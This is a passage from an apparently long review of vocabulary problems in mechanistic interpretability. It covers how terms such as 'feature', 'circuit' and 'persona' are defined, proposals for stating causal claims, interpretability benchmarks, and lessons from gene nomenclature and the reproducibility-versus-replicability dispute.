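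A narrow definition of "persona" might also assume the answer to an open question. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens misaligned personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that it can also damage the model's ability to tell personas apart. After such training, models that answered questionnaires in character gave more extreme ratings and were less consistent when asked again. The two explanations are compatible, but to compare them, researchers need a word that covers both traits and characters.

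A broad word also helps researchers find related work, and in this field they have often missed one another's papers. Using it to name a research area does little harm if authors use narrower terms for what they measured, as Lu and colleagues do with "role vector" and "trait vector". Moskvoretskii and colleagues could have reported that *trait* vectors appear within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and kept "persona" for the question of whether those traits together form a character.

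## Attempts to fix the vocabulary inside interpretability

Lu and colleagues' terms "role vector" and "trait vector" make clear what they measured, but only in their own paper. Other researchers have tried to fix terms for the whole field. Some have written glossaries, proposed that authors restate their claims in formal language, or built shared tests. Others want authors to disclose their assumptions, or want review to continue after publication. A glossary takes little time to consult, while some of the other remedies would require new experiments.

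### What researchers say is missing

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* reports on interviews with 15 people between December 2023 and September 2024. The interviewees did not share a definition of explainability, and 73% were not satisfied with the explanation methods they used. The paper concludes that the field needs clear definitions, but it also lists judging the quality of an explanation among the main difficulties that practitioners described.

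*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Most had used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output, and they named 16 techniques for it. Fifteen people did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Even so, 26 found the methods at least moderately helpful.

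The same team had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from leading machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With an error rate of around 12%, the true share of papers with such definitions could be quite far from 11%, but papers proposing new methods would still be much more common.

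Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that definitions should come before new methods, but their respondents' complaints suggest that agreed tests would help at least as much. The interviews concerned practical uses of explainable language processing, while the survey covered explainable AI more broadly. In their criticism, Moshkovitz and colleagues mostly exempt research that studies a model's internals for scientific understanding, so people who work on circuits or SAEs might answer differently.

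### Do the glossaries agree?

Nanda wrote his 2022 guide to be a "canonical source" for the concepts of mechanistic interpretability. Bereska and Gavves, whose 2024 review had a similar purpose, noted that the most accessible introductions were still scattered across blog posts and lists.

Bereska and Gavves, like Nanda, define mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering. They add that it aims to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode.

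Definitions of "feature" differ. Nanda defines a feature as a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code", and adds that people normally use the word only for properties the model represents. Bereska and Gavves define it as a unit of the representation that does not break down further. Suppose a model represents Python code in a plane, with one direction for "this is code" and another for "the language is Python". Nanda can call "Python code" a feature, but Bereska and Gavves would count the two directions as separate features. Joshi and colleagues, who define a feature as any subspace, would count the plane and every line through the origin in it.

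Nanda calls the term "circuit" "fairly fuzzy and poorly defined" and gives two accounts of it. In the first, a circuit is the part of a model that computes understandable features from earlier ones. In the second, which he credits to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, it is a set of components and connections sufficient for a computation. An attention head can belong to a circuit of the second kind even if nobody knows which features it handles.

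Nanda also knowingly changed the meaning of one term. According to him, the 2021 paper that introduced "QK circuit" used it for the product

*W*_Eᵀ*W*_Qᵀ*W*_K*W*_E

where *W*_E contains the starting vector for each token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this is a matrix of 50,000 by 50,000 numbers, and each number shows how strongly one token attends to another. Nanda uses the term only for the middle part, *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K, which has 768 by 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and applies to any pair of vectors in the residual stream. The section on circuits followed his usage. He prefers it, but warns that it "could easily get confusing".

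A glossary is most useful when it splits a broad term into narrower ones. Nanda distinguishes zero ablation, mean ablation and random ablation, which replaces an activation with the one from a randomly chosen input. If an activation always lies between 100 and 102, setting it to zero may disrupt everything that depends on it, while setting it to the mean changes it very little. But if activations lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre, where no normal activation lies. Readers who see "mean ablation" instead of "ablation" know which problem to look for.

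Definitions also go out of date. One reader pointed out that Nanda's entries for activation patching, causal tracing and resample ablation no longer matched the definitions in another of his posts. In the forum thread *What is a circuit?*, a newcomer asks what "circuit" and "feature" mean. The respondent recommends Nanda's glossary and explains that "these days" researchers call a property of the input a feature and the model's internal representation of it a latent. Google DeepMind's researchers had proposed "latent" for a unit of an SAE, to distinguish it from what the model represents, so anyone who followed the respondent's usage would lose that distinction.

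### Rewriting "this is the honesty feature"

Joshi and colleagues want authors to state three things instead of relying on words such as "feature" and "mechanism". The first is the estimand, the quantity that would answer the research question. The second is the intervention class, the kinds of change to the model that the claim covers. The third is the equivalence class, the set of all explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

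They also want authors to match their claims to a "ladder" of causal questions devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Association: do A and B occur together?
2. Intervention: does changing A change B?
3. Counterfactual: for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?

Evidence on one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Probing gives evidence on the first rung and activation patching on the second, so a probing result alone does not establish a second-rung claim.

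Suppose researchers compare a model's activations on honest and dishonest answers, find a direction *v* that separates them and call it "the honesty feature". Joshi and colleagues point out that honesty and formality are indistinguishable if they always occur together in the examples. If every honest answer was formal and every dishonest one was casual, at least three explanations fit the data. The table shows how far an activation would extend along *v* under each:

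| Answer | *v* tracks honesty | *v* tracks formality | *v* tracks both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and formal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dishonest and casual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest and casual | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dishonest and formal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The researchers saw only the first two kinds of answer, for which all three explanations predict the same numbers. They then add *v* to the activations, and the model answers more honestly. This doesn't rule out formality, because a formal style might itself make the model more honest. In the form that Joshi and colleagues recommend, the claim becomes:

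- Estimand: the average change in the share of honest answers to a stated set of questions when we add *v*.
- Intervention class: adding between one and four units of *v* at layer 12.
- Equivalence class: *v* carries honesty, formality or some mixture of the two.

The original sentence was shorter but implied more. "The" implied that *v* was the only such direction, "honesty" that *v* didn't represent formality, and "feature" that the model uses *v*. The longer version also suggests a next experiment, collecting honest casual answers and dishonest formal ones.

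Researchers don't always have to narrow the equivalence class to a single explanation. A classifier can work as long as honest and dishonest answers remain separable, whatever *v* represents. Joshi and colleagues argue that steering requires identifying at least the subspace for a concept, and that editing a particular piece of knowledge requires identifying its individual elements.

In a pilot study, they estimated how often authors use stronger language than their methods support. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted 186 claims from 50 papers and placed the method and the wording of each on the ladder. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, or 47.0% not counting conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain the stronger wording.

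These percentages are uncertain, because when seven language models coded the same claims, the share with overly strong wording ranged from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also stress that they measured how a reader could interpret the wording, not whether the findings were wrong.

Their own materials are inconsistent about "encodes". The coding guide puts the word on the third rung, but the checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. An author who trains a probe and writes that a model "encodes" sentiment has overclaimed by two rungs according to the guide, but not at all according to the checklist.

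Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, offer five principles instead of a form to fill in. They ask researchers to:

- treat the choice of object, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis
- distinguish information that is present from information the model uses
- distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does
- work out how the components depend on one another
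- check which parts of the explanation stay the same in other conditions or models

A further principle, which applies to all of these, is that results depend on how researchers measure them.

Hu and colleagues use examples from neuroscience to show why an intervention alone can be ambiguous. Briefly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the singing recovers. Someone could call the region "necessary for song" after the first experiment and "unnecessary" after the second. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs downstream regions. They recommend stating which operation a component performs and predicting what should and should not change when it is disturbed.

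The two proposals conflict over the word "represent". Hu and colleagues call information "merely represented" if someone can decode it, whether or not the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues say that decoding alone does not justify writing that a model "represents" something.

### A benchmark as a definition

Researchers can also avoid arguing over a definition by agreeing on a measurement. Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues did this in 2025 with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable.

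In the circuit track, each method produces circuits of several sizes. The benchmark measures how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers:

*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(empty))

Here *m* is a score for the task, such as how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John", and "empty" means a circuit with no connections. If *m* is 4 for the full model and 0 for the empty circuit, a circuit with a score of 4 has *f* = 1, and one with a score of 6 has *f* = 1.5. A circuit can score higher than the full model because it can leave out heads that, as Nanda describes, push GPT-2 small towards the wrong name.

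The circuit with *f* = 1.5 is better at the task, but the one with *f* = 1 is more like the model, so the benchmark scores task performance and similarity to the model separately. The first score averages *f* over the different circuit sizes, so higher is better. The second averages the distance between *f* and 1, so lower is better. Having two scores lets researchers see when they mean different things by "the best circuit".

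The other track starts with a proposed algorithm. When adding 26 and 17, for example, one variable in the algorithm is whether to carry a 1 into the tens column. A method has to find the part of the activation that stores this variable. Researchers test the method by copying that part into a run on 21 + 14, where there is nothing to carry. If the method has found the right part, the answer should change from 35 to 45. Distributed alignment search, which trains directions for a chosen variable, did best on this track, while SAE latents did no better than ordinary neurons. These results are strong evidence about how well the methods find variables that researchers have already named, but they don't show how well SAEs discover unexpected ones.

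A shared score gives everyone who uses it the same definition of "better", but it doesn't define what a circuit is or establish whether the highest-scoring circuit is the model's mechanism. In *Google PhD Fellowship*, a research statement, benchmark co-author Hanna writes that circuits made of components show which parts perform a task but not what each part means, so they "fall short of a full mechanistic explanation". Geng and colleagues found that a faithfulness score can also rank the worse of two circuits higher.

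In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues proposed relying even more on measurable tasks, with researchers judging their progress by success on tasks chosen to stand in for an ultimate goal, such as making AI systems safer. Joshi and colleagues replied that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail on the real goal. They cited probes built on SAE latents that stopped working well when the data changed. A test can therefore replace a definition only for cases similar to those it covers.

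### Ten papers and their unstated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state the conditions under which their evidence would single out a cause. In the toy network from the dispute about "illusions", for example, patching along (1, 1, 0) changed the output by switching on a number that is normally zero. To conclude that this direction normally carries *x*, a researcher has to assume that the patch did not activate an otherwise unused pathway. A large change in the output doesn't test this assumption, because the change would be just as large if the assumption were false.

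Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, SAEs, patching, probing and related methods:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly and 8 implicitly, none with a stated basis |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper test whether its claim could fail? | None fully, 3 partly, 7 not at all |
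| Does it treat a score such as faithfulness as enough to support a causal claim? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions, including Makelov and colleagues' paper on interpretability illusions, were both written to expose problems with existing methods.

This is useful evidence that prominent papers leave assumptions unstated, but Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. A second audit covered 30 papers and used two coders, who saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 had a section on identification assumptions, but the coders could not have established that from the abstracts. When rating how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions, the coders agreed on only 57% of the papers. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 papers as treating a score as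 causal support, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements.

They also criticize Wang and colleagues' study of the task with Mary and John too harshly, writing that it never engaged with the possibility that an intervention could activate a parallel pathway. But the study reported that when researchers disable the main heads, "backup" heads take over much of their function, which is a clear example of such a pathway. Wang and colleagues did not, however, list the absence of such pathways as an assumption.

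Lin and Liu propose five rules for authors:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
4. For each core assumption, test it, examine what happens if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

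Following the first rule takes a few extra words and would prevent many misreadings of probes. Following the fourth could require a new experiment. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate, and want reviewers to watch for this. Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu answer that authors can avoid the rules by describing their results without causal language.

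Lan and colleagues propose extending review beyond publication with a website where researchers could post replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small for a paper, and revise them at any time. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and an auditing system would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on.

Useful corrections already exist, but they are scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. For instance, someone who reads Nanda's glossary on his website won't see the forum comment about its outdated entries. A shared site could fix this, though Lan and colleagues accept that it would be much less useful without active participation. They also don't want its guidelines to become a definitive checklist of correctness.

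### Uptake so far

Researchers recommend the glossary and cite the formal proposals, but there is less evidence that they have changed how they write:

| Remedy | What an author has to do | Signs of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary | Look up a term and use its listed meaning | Forum users recommend it to newcomers, but reviews give other definitions |
| Causal restatement | State the estimand, interventions and remaining explanations | Accepted at ICML 2026 as a position paper and cited by Hu and colleagues |
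| Five principles | Decide which gaps between evidence and claim a study addresses | Too recent to judge |
| Benchmark | Run a method on shared tasks and report its scores | Has public leaderboards, which Lan and colleagues compare to their own plan |
| Disclosure rules | State the assumptions and test or examine each one | A proposal to conferences |
| Continuous review | Post results and respond to criticism after publication | A proposal, though an existing site called ARBOR already hosts open collaborations |

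Hu and colleagues cite the causal proposal but build their principles around other terms, so a citation is weak evidence of adoption. Lin and Liu do not cite the proposal, although it appeared three months before their audit and also recommends that authors separate what they measured from what they infer. Researchers trying to fix the field's vocabulary can evidently miss each other's work too.

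Authors also have more incentive to use the benchmark than to list their assumptions. The benchmark gives them a score that may show their method is better than its rivals, while listing assumptions may only give reviewers more to criticise, which puts authors at a disadvantage if others don't list theirs. Lin and Liu therefore want NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three leading machine learning conferences, to add the rules to the checklists authors complete when submitting a paper.

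## Controlled glossaries: evidence from other fields and the arguments

A glossary such as Nanda's records what one author meant by each term at the time of writing. A controlled glossary also has a procedure for keeping meanings stable and changing them openly. Biologists maintain two very large controlled glossaries. Computer science is a cautionary example, because its researchers spent years using "reproduced" and "replicated" in opposite senses.

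### How biologists manage their terms

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) has approved names for human genes since the late 1970s. Seal, Braschi and colleagues (2025), in *Genenames.org*, report that it had named 44,476 genes by September 2025. Part of the entry for one gene looks like this:

- Identifier: HGNC:1152
- Approved symbol: POPDC1
- Previous symbol: BVES, short for "blood vessel epicardial substance"
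- Status: stable, which means the committee does not expect to change the symbol again

The committee dropped the symbol BVES because the gene is not specifically active in blood vessels. The gene's identifier stayed the same, so databases that had stored it still pointed to the right gene. Someone who finds "BVES" in an old paper can look up the current symbol.

The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary for what genes do. The term "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" has the identifier GO:0003700. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports 39,906 terms in the July 2025 release. The curators had added 768 terms and retired 4,173 since November 2022. They mark retired identifiers as obsolete, name replacements where possible, and don't reuse the old identifiers. They also ask researchers to cite the release they used, since the same analysis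 can give different results with a different release.

A gene's identifier belongs to a DNA sequence, so the committee can rename the gene without changing what the identifier refers to. A Gene Ontology term's meaning is fixed only by its definition. If curators changed the definition substantially but kept the identifier, older papers would seem to make claims that their authors never made. Most interpretability terms also depend on their definitions alone. SAE latents are closer to genes, because each latent in a released SAE has a permanent number.

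### Benefits and costs

Standard gene symbols can make papers easier to find and reduce data errors. Researchers first published one gene under the name "AIR". *A short guide to long non-coding RNA gene nomenclature* reports that a search for "AIR" in the medical database PubMed returned more than 220,000 unrelated results, while the approved symbol "AIRN" returned only the 10 relevant papers. *The importance of being the HGNC* (Bruford, Braschi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the committee changed 27 gene symbols, including MARCH1, because Microsoft Excel was converting them into dates. One study had found errors of this kind in about a fifth of published datasets.

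These examples come from people who work on gene names, and Bruford and colleagues were also arguing for funding. *Ambiguity about Splicing Factor 3b Subunit 3 (SF3B3) and Sin3A Associated Protein* (Metselaar, Hos and colleagues, 2021) provides independent evidence that a shared name can lead to research errors. Biologists named a protein SAP130 in 1999, and others gave an unrelated protein the same name in 2003. The first protein can activate the immune system. Three papers in 2020 were meant to study it but used materials made for the second protein. Two used the wrong genetic primers and one used the wrong antibody.

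Approved names did not prevent this. The committee had approved the symbol SF3B3 for the first protein's gene in 2000, but 34 of the 59 papers about that protein still called it SAP130. In 2006 the committee added to the problem by approving "SAP130" for the second gene, although papers were already using it for the first. Metselaar and colleagues found 437 human genes with an unofficial name that is another gene's official symbol. The problem also exists in mice, where "Arg1" is the official symbol of one gene and an older name for another. *Protein-coding genes in humans and model mammals (mouse, rat and pig)* (Juszczak, Pareek and colleagues, 2025) concludes that extra information, such as a stable identifier, is needed to identify such genes clearly.

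Controlled glossaries take a lot of work to maintain. The latest paper on the Gene Ontology has more than 100 authors, and removing one group of terms from the ontology meant reviewing over 2,000 annotations (statements that link a gene to a term) by hand. The gene committee, which is much smaller, has recently lost staff, and a gap in funding forced some of its members to work elsewhere for several months. Interpretability has far fewer terms than biology has genes, so a glossary would need fewer people, but it would still need some for as long as researchers used it.

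### How "reproduced" and "replicated" changed places

Around 1990, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout began requiring his students to prepare their theses so that colleagues could regenerate the figures with a single command, a practice he called reproducible research. In 2006, Peng and colleagues reserved "replication" for independent studies with new data. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces the opposite usage in computing, with the two terms swapped, to a 2009 workshop paper by Drummond, whose only justification was "I think it reasonable".

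Plesser (2018) is more sympathetic to Drummond in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*. In analytical chemistry, "reproducibility" had long meant agreement between measurements made in different laboratories, and Drummond was trying to make computing's usage match that of the experimental sciences. Both sides could therefore appeal to an established convention. Barba recounts that two consecutive speakers at a 2011 workshop gave opposite definitions.

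In 2016, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society that publishes computing research, adopted Drummond's usage for badges that it attaches to papers. Four years later, it exchanged the two definitions:

| What a different team did | Badge until mid-May 2020 | Badge since then |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained the result with the authors' own materials, such as code and data | Results Replicated | Results Reproduced |
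| Obtained the result with materials it had developed independently | Results Reproduced | Results Replicated |

ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the National Information Standards Organization (NISO) had recommended that ACM match the usage of other sciences. ACM called the old badges version 1.0 and the new ones version 1.1. It promised to add each paper's badge history to its online library, with links to the right definitions, but it did not alter the papers.

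Someone who sees "Results Replicated" on a saved copy of a 2019 paper may therefore think that another team built its own materials, when it had only reused the original ones. A "Results Reproduced" badge from the same year causes the opposite mistake, making the evidence look weaker than it was. Anyone who counts badges over several years without checking their versions will mix the two kinds of evidence.

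Conference organisers followed the change. sysartifacts' *Available Badges* warns readers that ACM had swapped the words, and SC22, the 2022 supercomputing conference, based its badges on NISO's definitions. ACM could swap the words because it awards the badges and can attach a version to each. Nobody could attach a version to the word "replicated" in earlier papers, and even a paper's date doesn't show which convention its author followed.

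The terms have still not settled. In December 2025, the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledged that some of the organisation's own "Reproducibility Projects" had collected new data and were therefore what most people call replications. It adopted "repeatability" as an umbrella term for three kinds of check:

- Reproduction: the same data and the same analysis
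- Robustness: the same data and a reasonable alternative analysis
- Replication: independent data

ACM uses "repeatability" for a single team getting its own result again. ACM and the Center for Open Science also draw the line between reproduction and replication differently. Suppose a second team writes its own code for an ablation study but uses the original model, prompts and analysis. The Center for Open Science's definitions make this a reproduction, because the data are the same. ACM requires independently developed materials for a replication. Here the code is new but the prompts are not, so the study doesn't fit ACM's reproduction badge or its replication badge well.

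Plesser recommended adding a label to the disputed word, as Goodman and colleagues had proposed in 2016. "Methods reproducibility" means giving enough detail for someone to repeat the same procedures, and "results reproducibility" means getting the same results from an independent study. These names are longer but much harder to reverse by accident. ACM and the Center for Open Science have since defined the short words again instead of adding labels.

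### "Guideline" in visualisation research

The Center for Open Science describes agreement on terms as a sign that a field is maturing. *Guidelines Are Not Rules* (Chinni, Rahman and colleagues, August 2026) gives some reason to doubt that fields reach this agreement without help, so interpretability researchers may not be able to simply wait for it. The researchers studied how people who design charts and other data displays use words such as "guideline", "recommendation" and "principle".

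In a survey of 13 experts, ratings of how strict a "guideline" is spanned the whole scale, while most of the experts agreed that a "standard" is strict. Another 42 researchers rated 17 terms and placed "guideline" near the middle on average. That average could mean that everyone considers guidelines moderately strict, so the wide spread in the smaller survey is better evidence of disagreement.

Chinni and colleagues then examined 3,877 papers from the field's main conference, published between 1990 and 2024. A language model classified every use of the terms, and the researchers checked by hand the uses it had labelled as guidance based on a paper's own work. They found such guidance in 319 papers. From 1990 to 2011, an average of 1.0% of each year's papers used "guideline" for their guidance, compared with 6.9% from 2018 to 2024. "Recommendation" rose from 0.5% to 6.3% and "consideration"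 from 0.3% to 6.4%. One paper used "guideline" for a set of numerical measures, and another used it for tentative advice from an experiment.

Chinni and colleagues conclude that this ambiguous vocabulary has become more common over the past decade instead of becoming more precise. Their data support a slightly weaker claim, because they compared averages for two periods, which they acknowledge doesn't show a steady yearly rise, and did not measure whether individual uses became vaguer. Using several words can also be reasonable if the papers offer different kinds of advice. But the field had more than 30 years to settle on clear meanings, and its researchers still disagree about the most common term.

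### The case for a controlled glossary

A glossary could make results easier to compare. The studies in the section on features measured the consistency of SAEs in different ways. If each measure had its own name and identifier, readers would see at once that the numbers are different quantities. Careful readers can already learn this from the methods sections, but many people read only the abstract. A glossary would still not let readers convert one measure into another.

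A controlled glossary could also make the literature easier to search. Someone who looked up "activation patching" would learn the other names that earlier papers used for it. These names are not exact synonyms, and treating them as such would hide real differences. The Gene Ontology handles this with relations between terms, such as "is a subtype of". A glossary could list causal tracing as a subtype of activation patching, so that a search for the broader term would find both without equating them.

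Newcomers, especially those from outside machine learning, would have an easier start for the same reason. They would still have to learn the older words to read older papers, which is why biologists list a gene's previous symbols. The benefit to newcomers is plausible, but none of the evidence from biology or computing measures it.

With a controlled glossary, fewer researchers might claim a replication by mistake. Jacopin called two different positions the "planning site", and separate terms would have made the difference harder to miss. But the protein papers suggest that names alone won't be enough. Of the 70 papers that Metselaar and colleagues reviewed, 16 did not describe their materials well enough to check which protein they had studied. An antibody's catalogue number would have settled the question. The equivalent in interpretability is reporting the exact model, layer, token position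 and latent number.

### The case against, and the replies

Defining a term too early can make a mistaken theory harder to correct. If a glossary had defined a feature as a single direction in 2022, the circular representation of weekdays that researchers reported in 2024 would not have counted as a feature, and reviewers might have treated the discovery as a misuse of the word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a related danger, "interpretive lock-in", which mainly concerns language models that apply one meaning to a contested term such as "hate speech". Once people build on that meaning, the question becomes hard to reopen.

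A controlled vocabulary can change as the science does, as the Gene Ontology in biology has. It used to have terms such as "methylated histone binding", for proteins that attach to chemically marked histones (the proteins around which DNA winds). Because these terms did not capture why the binding mattered, the curators replaced them with terms that specify whether a protein adds a mark, removes it or responds to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves consider decisions by institutions less worrying than decisions by language models, because institutions usually have known authors and procedures that people can challenge.

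This reply is only partly convincing. The curators could make the change because they had people to review the affected annotations. Biologists also knew that the proteins existed and attached to histones, whereas interpretability researchers still disagree about whether models have a fixed set of features. A glossary for such a young field should therefore describe the ways each term is used without declaring one correct.

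Another objection is that nobody could enforce the terms. Interpretability researchers often publish on blogs, forums and preprint sites, where no editor checks their wording. Even in biology, where journals can ask authors to use official symbols, more than half of the papers on SF3B3 used the wrong name. Visualisation researchers built a public website for discussing guidelines, and a later study of 248 posts found limited uptake.

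Enforcement may not be necessary, though. The gene committee searches preprints for certain temporary symbols and agrees on better names with the authors before publication. It also changes official names when researchers have clearly settled on different ones. From 2001 to 2009, the official symbol of one gene was FRAP1, but almost everyone wrote "mTOR", for "mammalian target of rapamycin". The word "mammalian" did not suit the same gene in chickens and fish. After contacting 115 researchers, the committee and its counterpart for mice adopted "MTOR" and changed the first word of the full name to "mechanistic". An interpretability glossary could likewise record what people write and link each use to a sense. Nobody would have to follow the glossary for this to work, but somebody would have to keep it up to date.

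The objection that precision can damage cooperation is harder to answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss Star and Griesemer's idea of "boundary objects", shared categories loose enough for different communities to work together without giving up their own views. Diplomats sometimes deliberately leave clauses open to interpretation for this reason. If somebody defines such a term precisely, the parties may discover that they never agreed, and their cooperation can collapse.

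The broad cultural sense of "mechanistic interpretability" has helped people with different methods share workshops and funding, and a strict official definition would exclude some of them. A glossary can avoid excluding them by listing the phrase as the name of a research area, with no test for membership, and defining only the narrower terms that people use to report results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would probably accept this division, since they also give "interpretability" as an example of a research term whose shifting definitions slow cumulative progress. Even so, two groups who both enjoy studying "features" may be less eager to collaborate once a glossary shows that they study different things.

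### A sample entry for "feature"

Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, propose a useful format for glossary entries. They work for companies that deal with industrial data, where the label "DISCH" can refer to different locations on different air-handling units. Each entry would state a definition, the equipment it covers, its supporting source, a version and a responsible person. People would also record which version they used for each decision, so that they could find the decisions to review if the entry later changed. Akhtar and Freeman don't show that such a glossary improves decisions, but their format suits a word with several meanings.

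An entry for "feature" along these lines might contain five senses, one of them retired:

| Identifier | Preferred term | Definition | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEAT:1 | Input property | A property of a text, image or other input, such as "is Python code" | People can label inputs for it without running the model |
| FEAT:2 | SAE latent | One unit of a named sparse autoencoder | It has a number in that SAE |
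| FEAT:3 (retired) | Feature direction | A single direction in activation space that stands for an input property | None agreed |
| FEAT:4 | Decodable property | An input property that a probe can read at a stated layer of a named model | On new inputs, the probe does much better than the same kind of probe trained on random labels |
| FEAT:5 | Used property | An input property whose trace in a named model's activations affects its output on ordinary inputs | Removing the trace weakens a behaviour named in advance, and removing a random part of the same size does not |

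The rest of the entry would say:

- Scope: trained neural networks. In traditional machine learning, a feature is a variable that an engineer supplies.
- Other names: "attribute" for FEAT:1, and "SAE feature" or "dictionary element" for FEAT:2.
- Sources: Smith's forum post for FEAT:1 and FEAT:2, and a named paper for each of the others.
- Responsible person: a named editor who answers objections in public.
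- Version 1.0: added FEAT:1, FEAT:2 and FEAT:3.
- Version 2.0: retired FEAT:3, because it excluded circles and did not say whether the model used the direction. Added FEAT:4 and FEAT:5 as replacements.

The preferred terms avoid "represented", which Joshi and colleagues use differently from Hu and colleagues. Upkeep would take work because the change record lists two possible replacements for FEAT:3, so software couldn't update older papers automatically. Somebody would have to read each paper to see whether its authors had only trained a probe or had also tested what the model used.

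Now consider the sentence "The small model has a feature for Python code, and the large model has the same feature." The entry gives it four possible meanings:

- FEAT:1: both models can receive Python code as input. This is true but trivial.
- FEAT:2: an SAE for each model has a latent that responds to Python code.
- FEAT:4: a probe can detect Python code from the activations of either model.
- FEAT:5: both models rely on recognising Python code when they produce some output.

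If the researchers had looked only at latents, they could instead write, "In the SAEs for both models, one latent responds mainly to Python code. We did not test whether either model uses this property." They could put the identifiers and the glossary version in an appendix, where they wouldn't interrupt the text.

The new version makes a smaller claim, and it also drops the word "same", which the entry for "feature" doesn't explain. The two latents might respond to the same texts but have different effects on the models, or the reverse. A glossary would need a separate entry for "same", which would probably be long, since Trott describes five ways in which two circuits can match.
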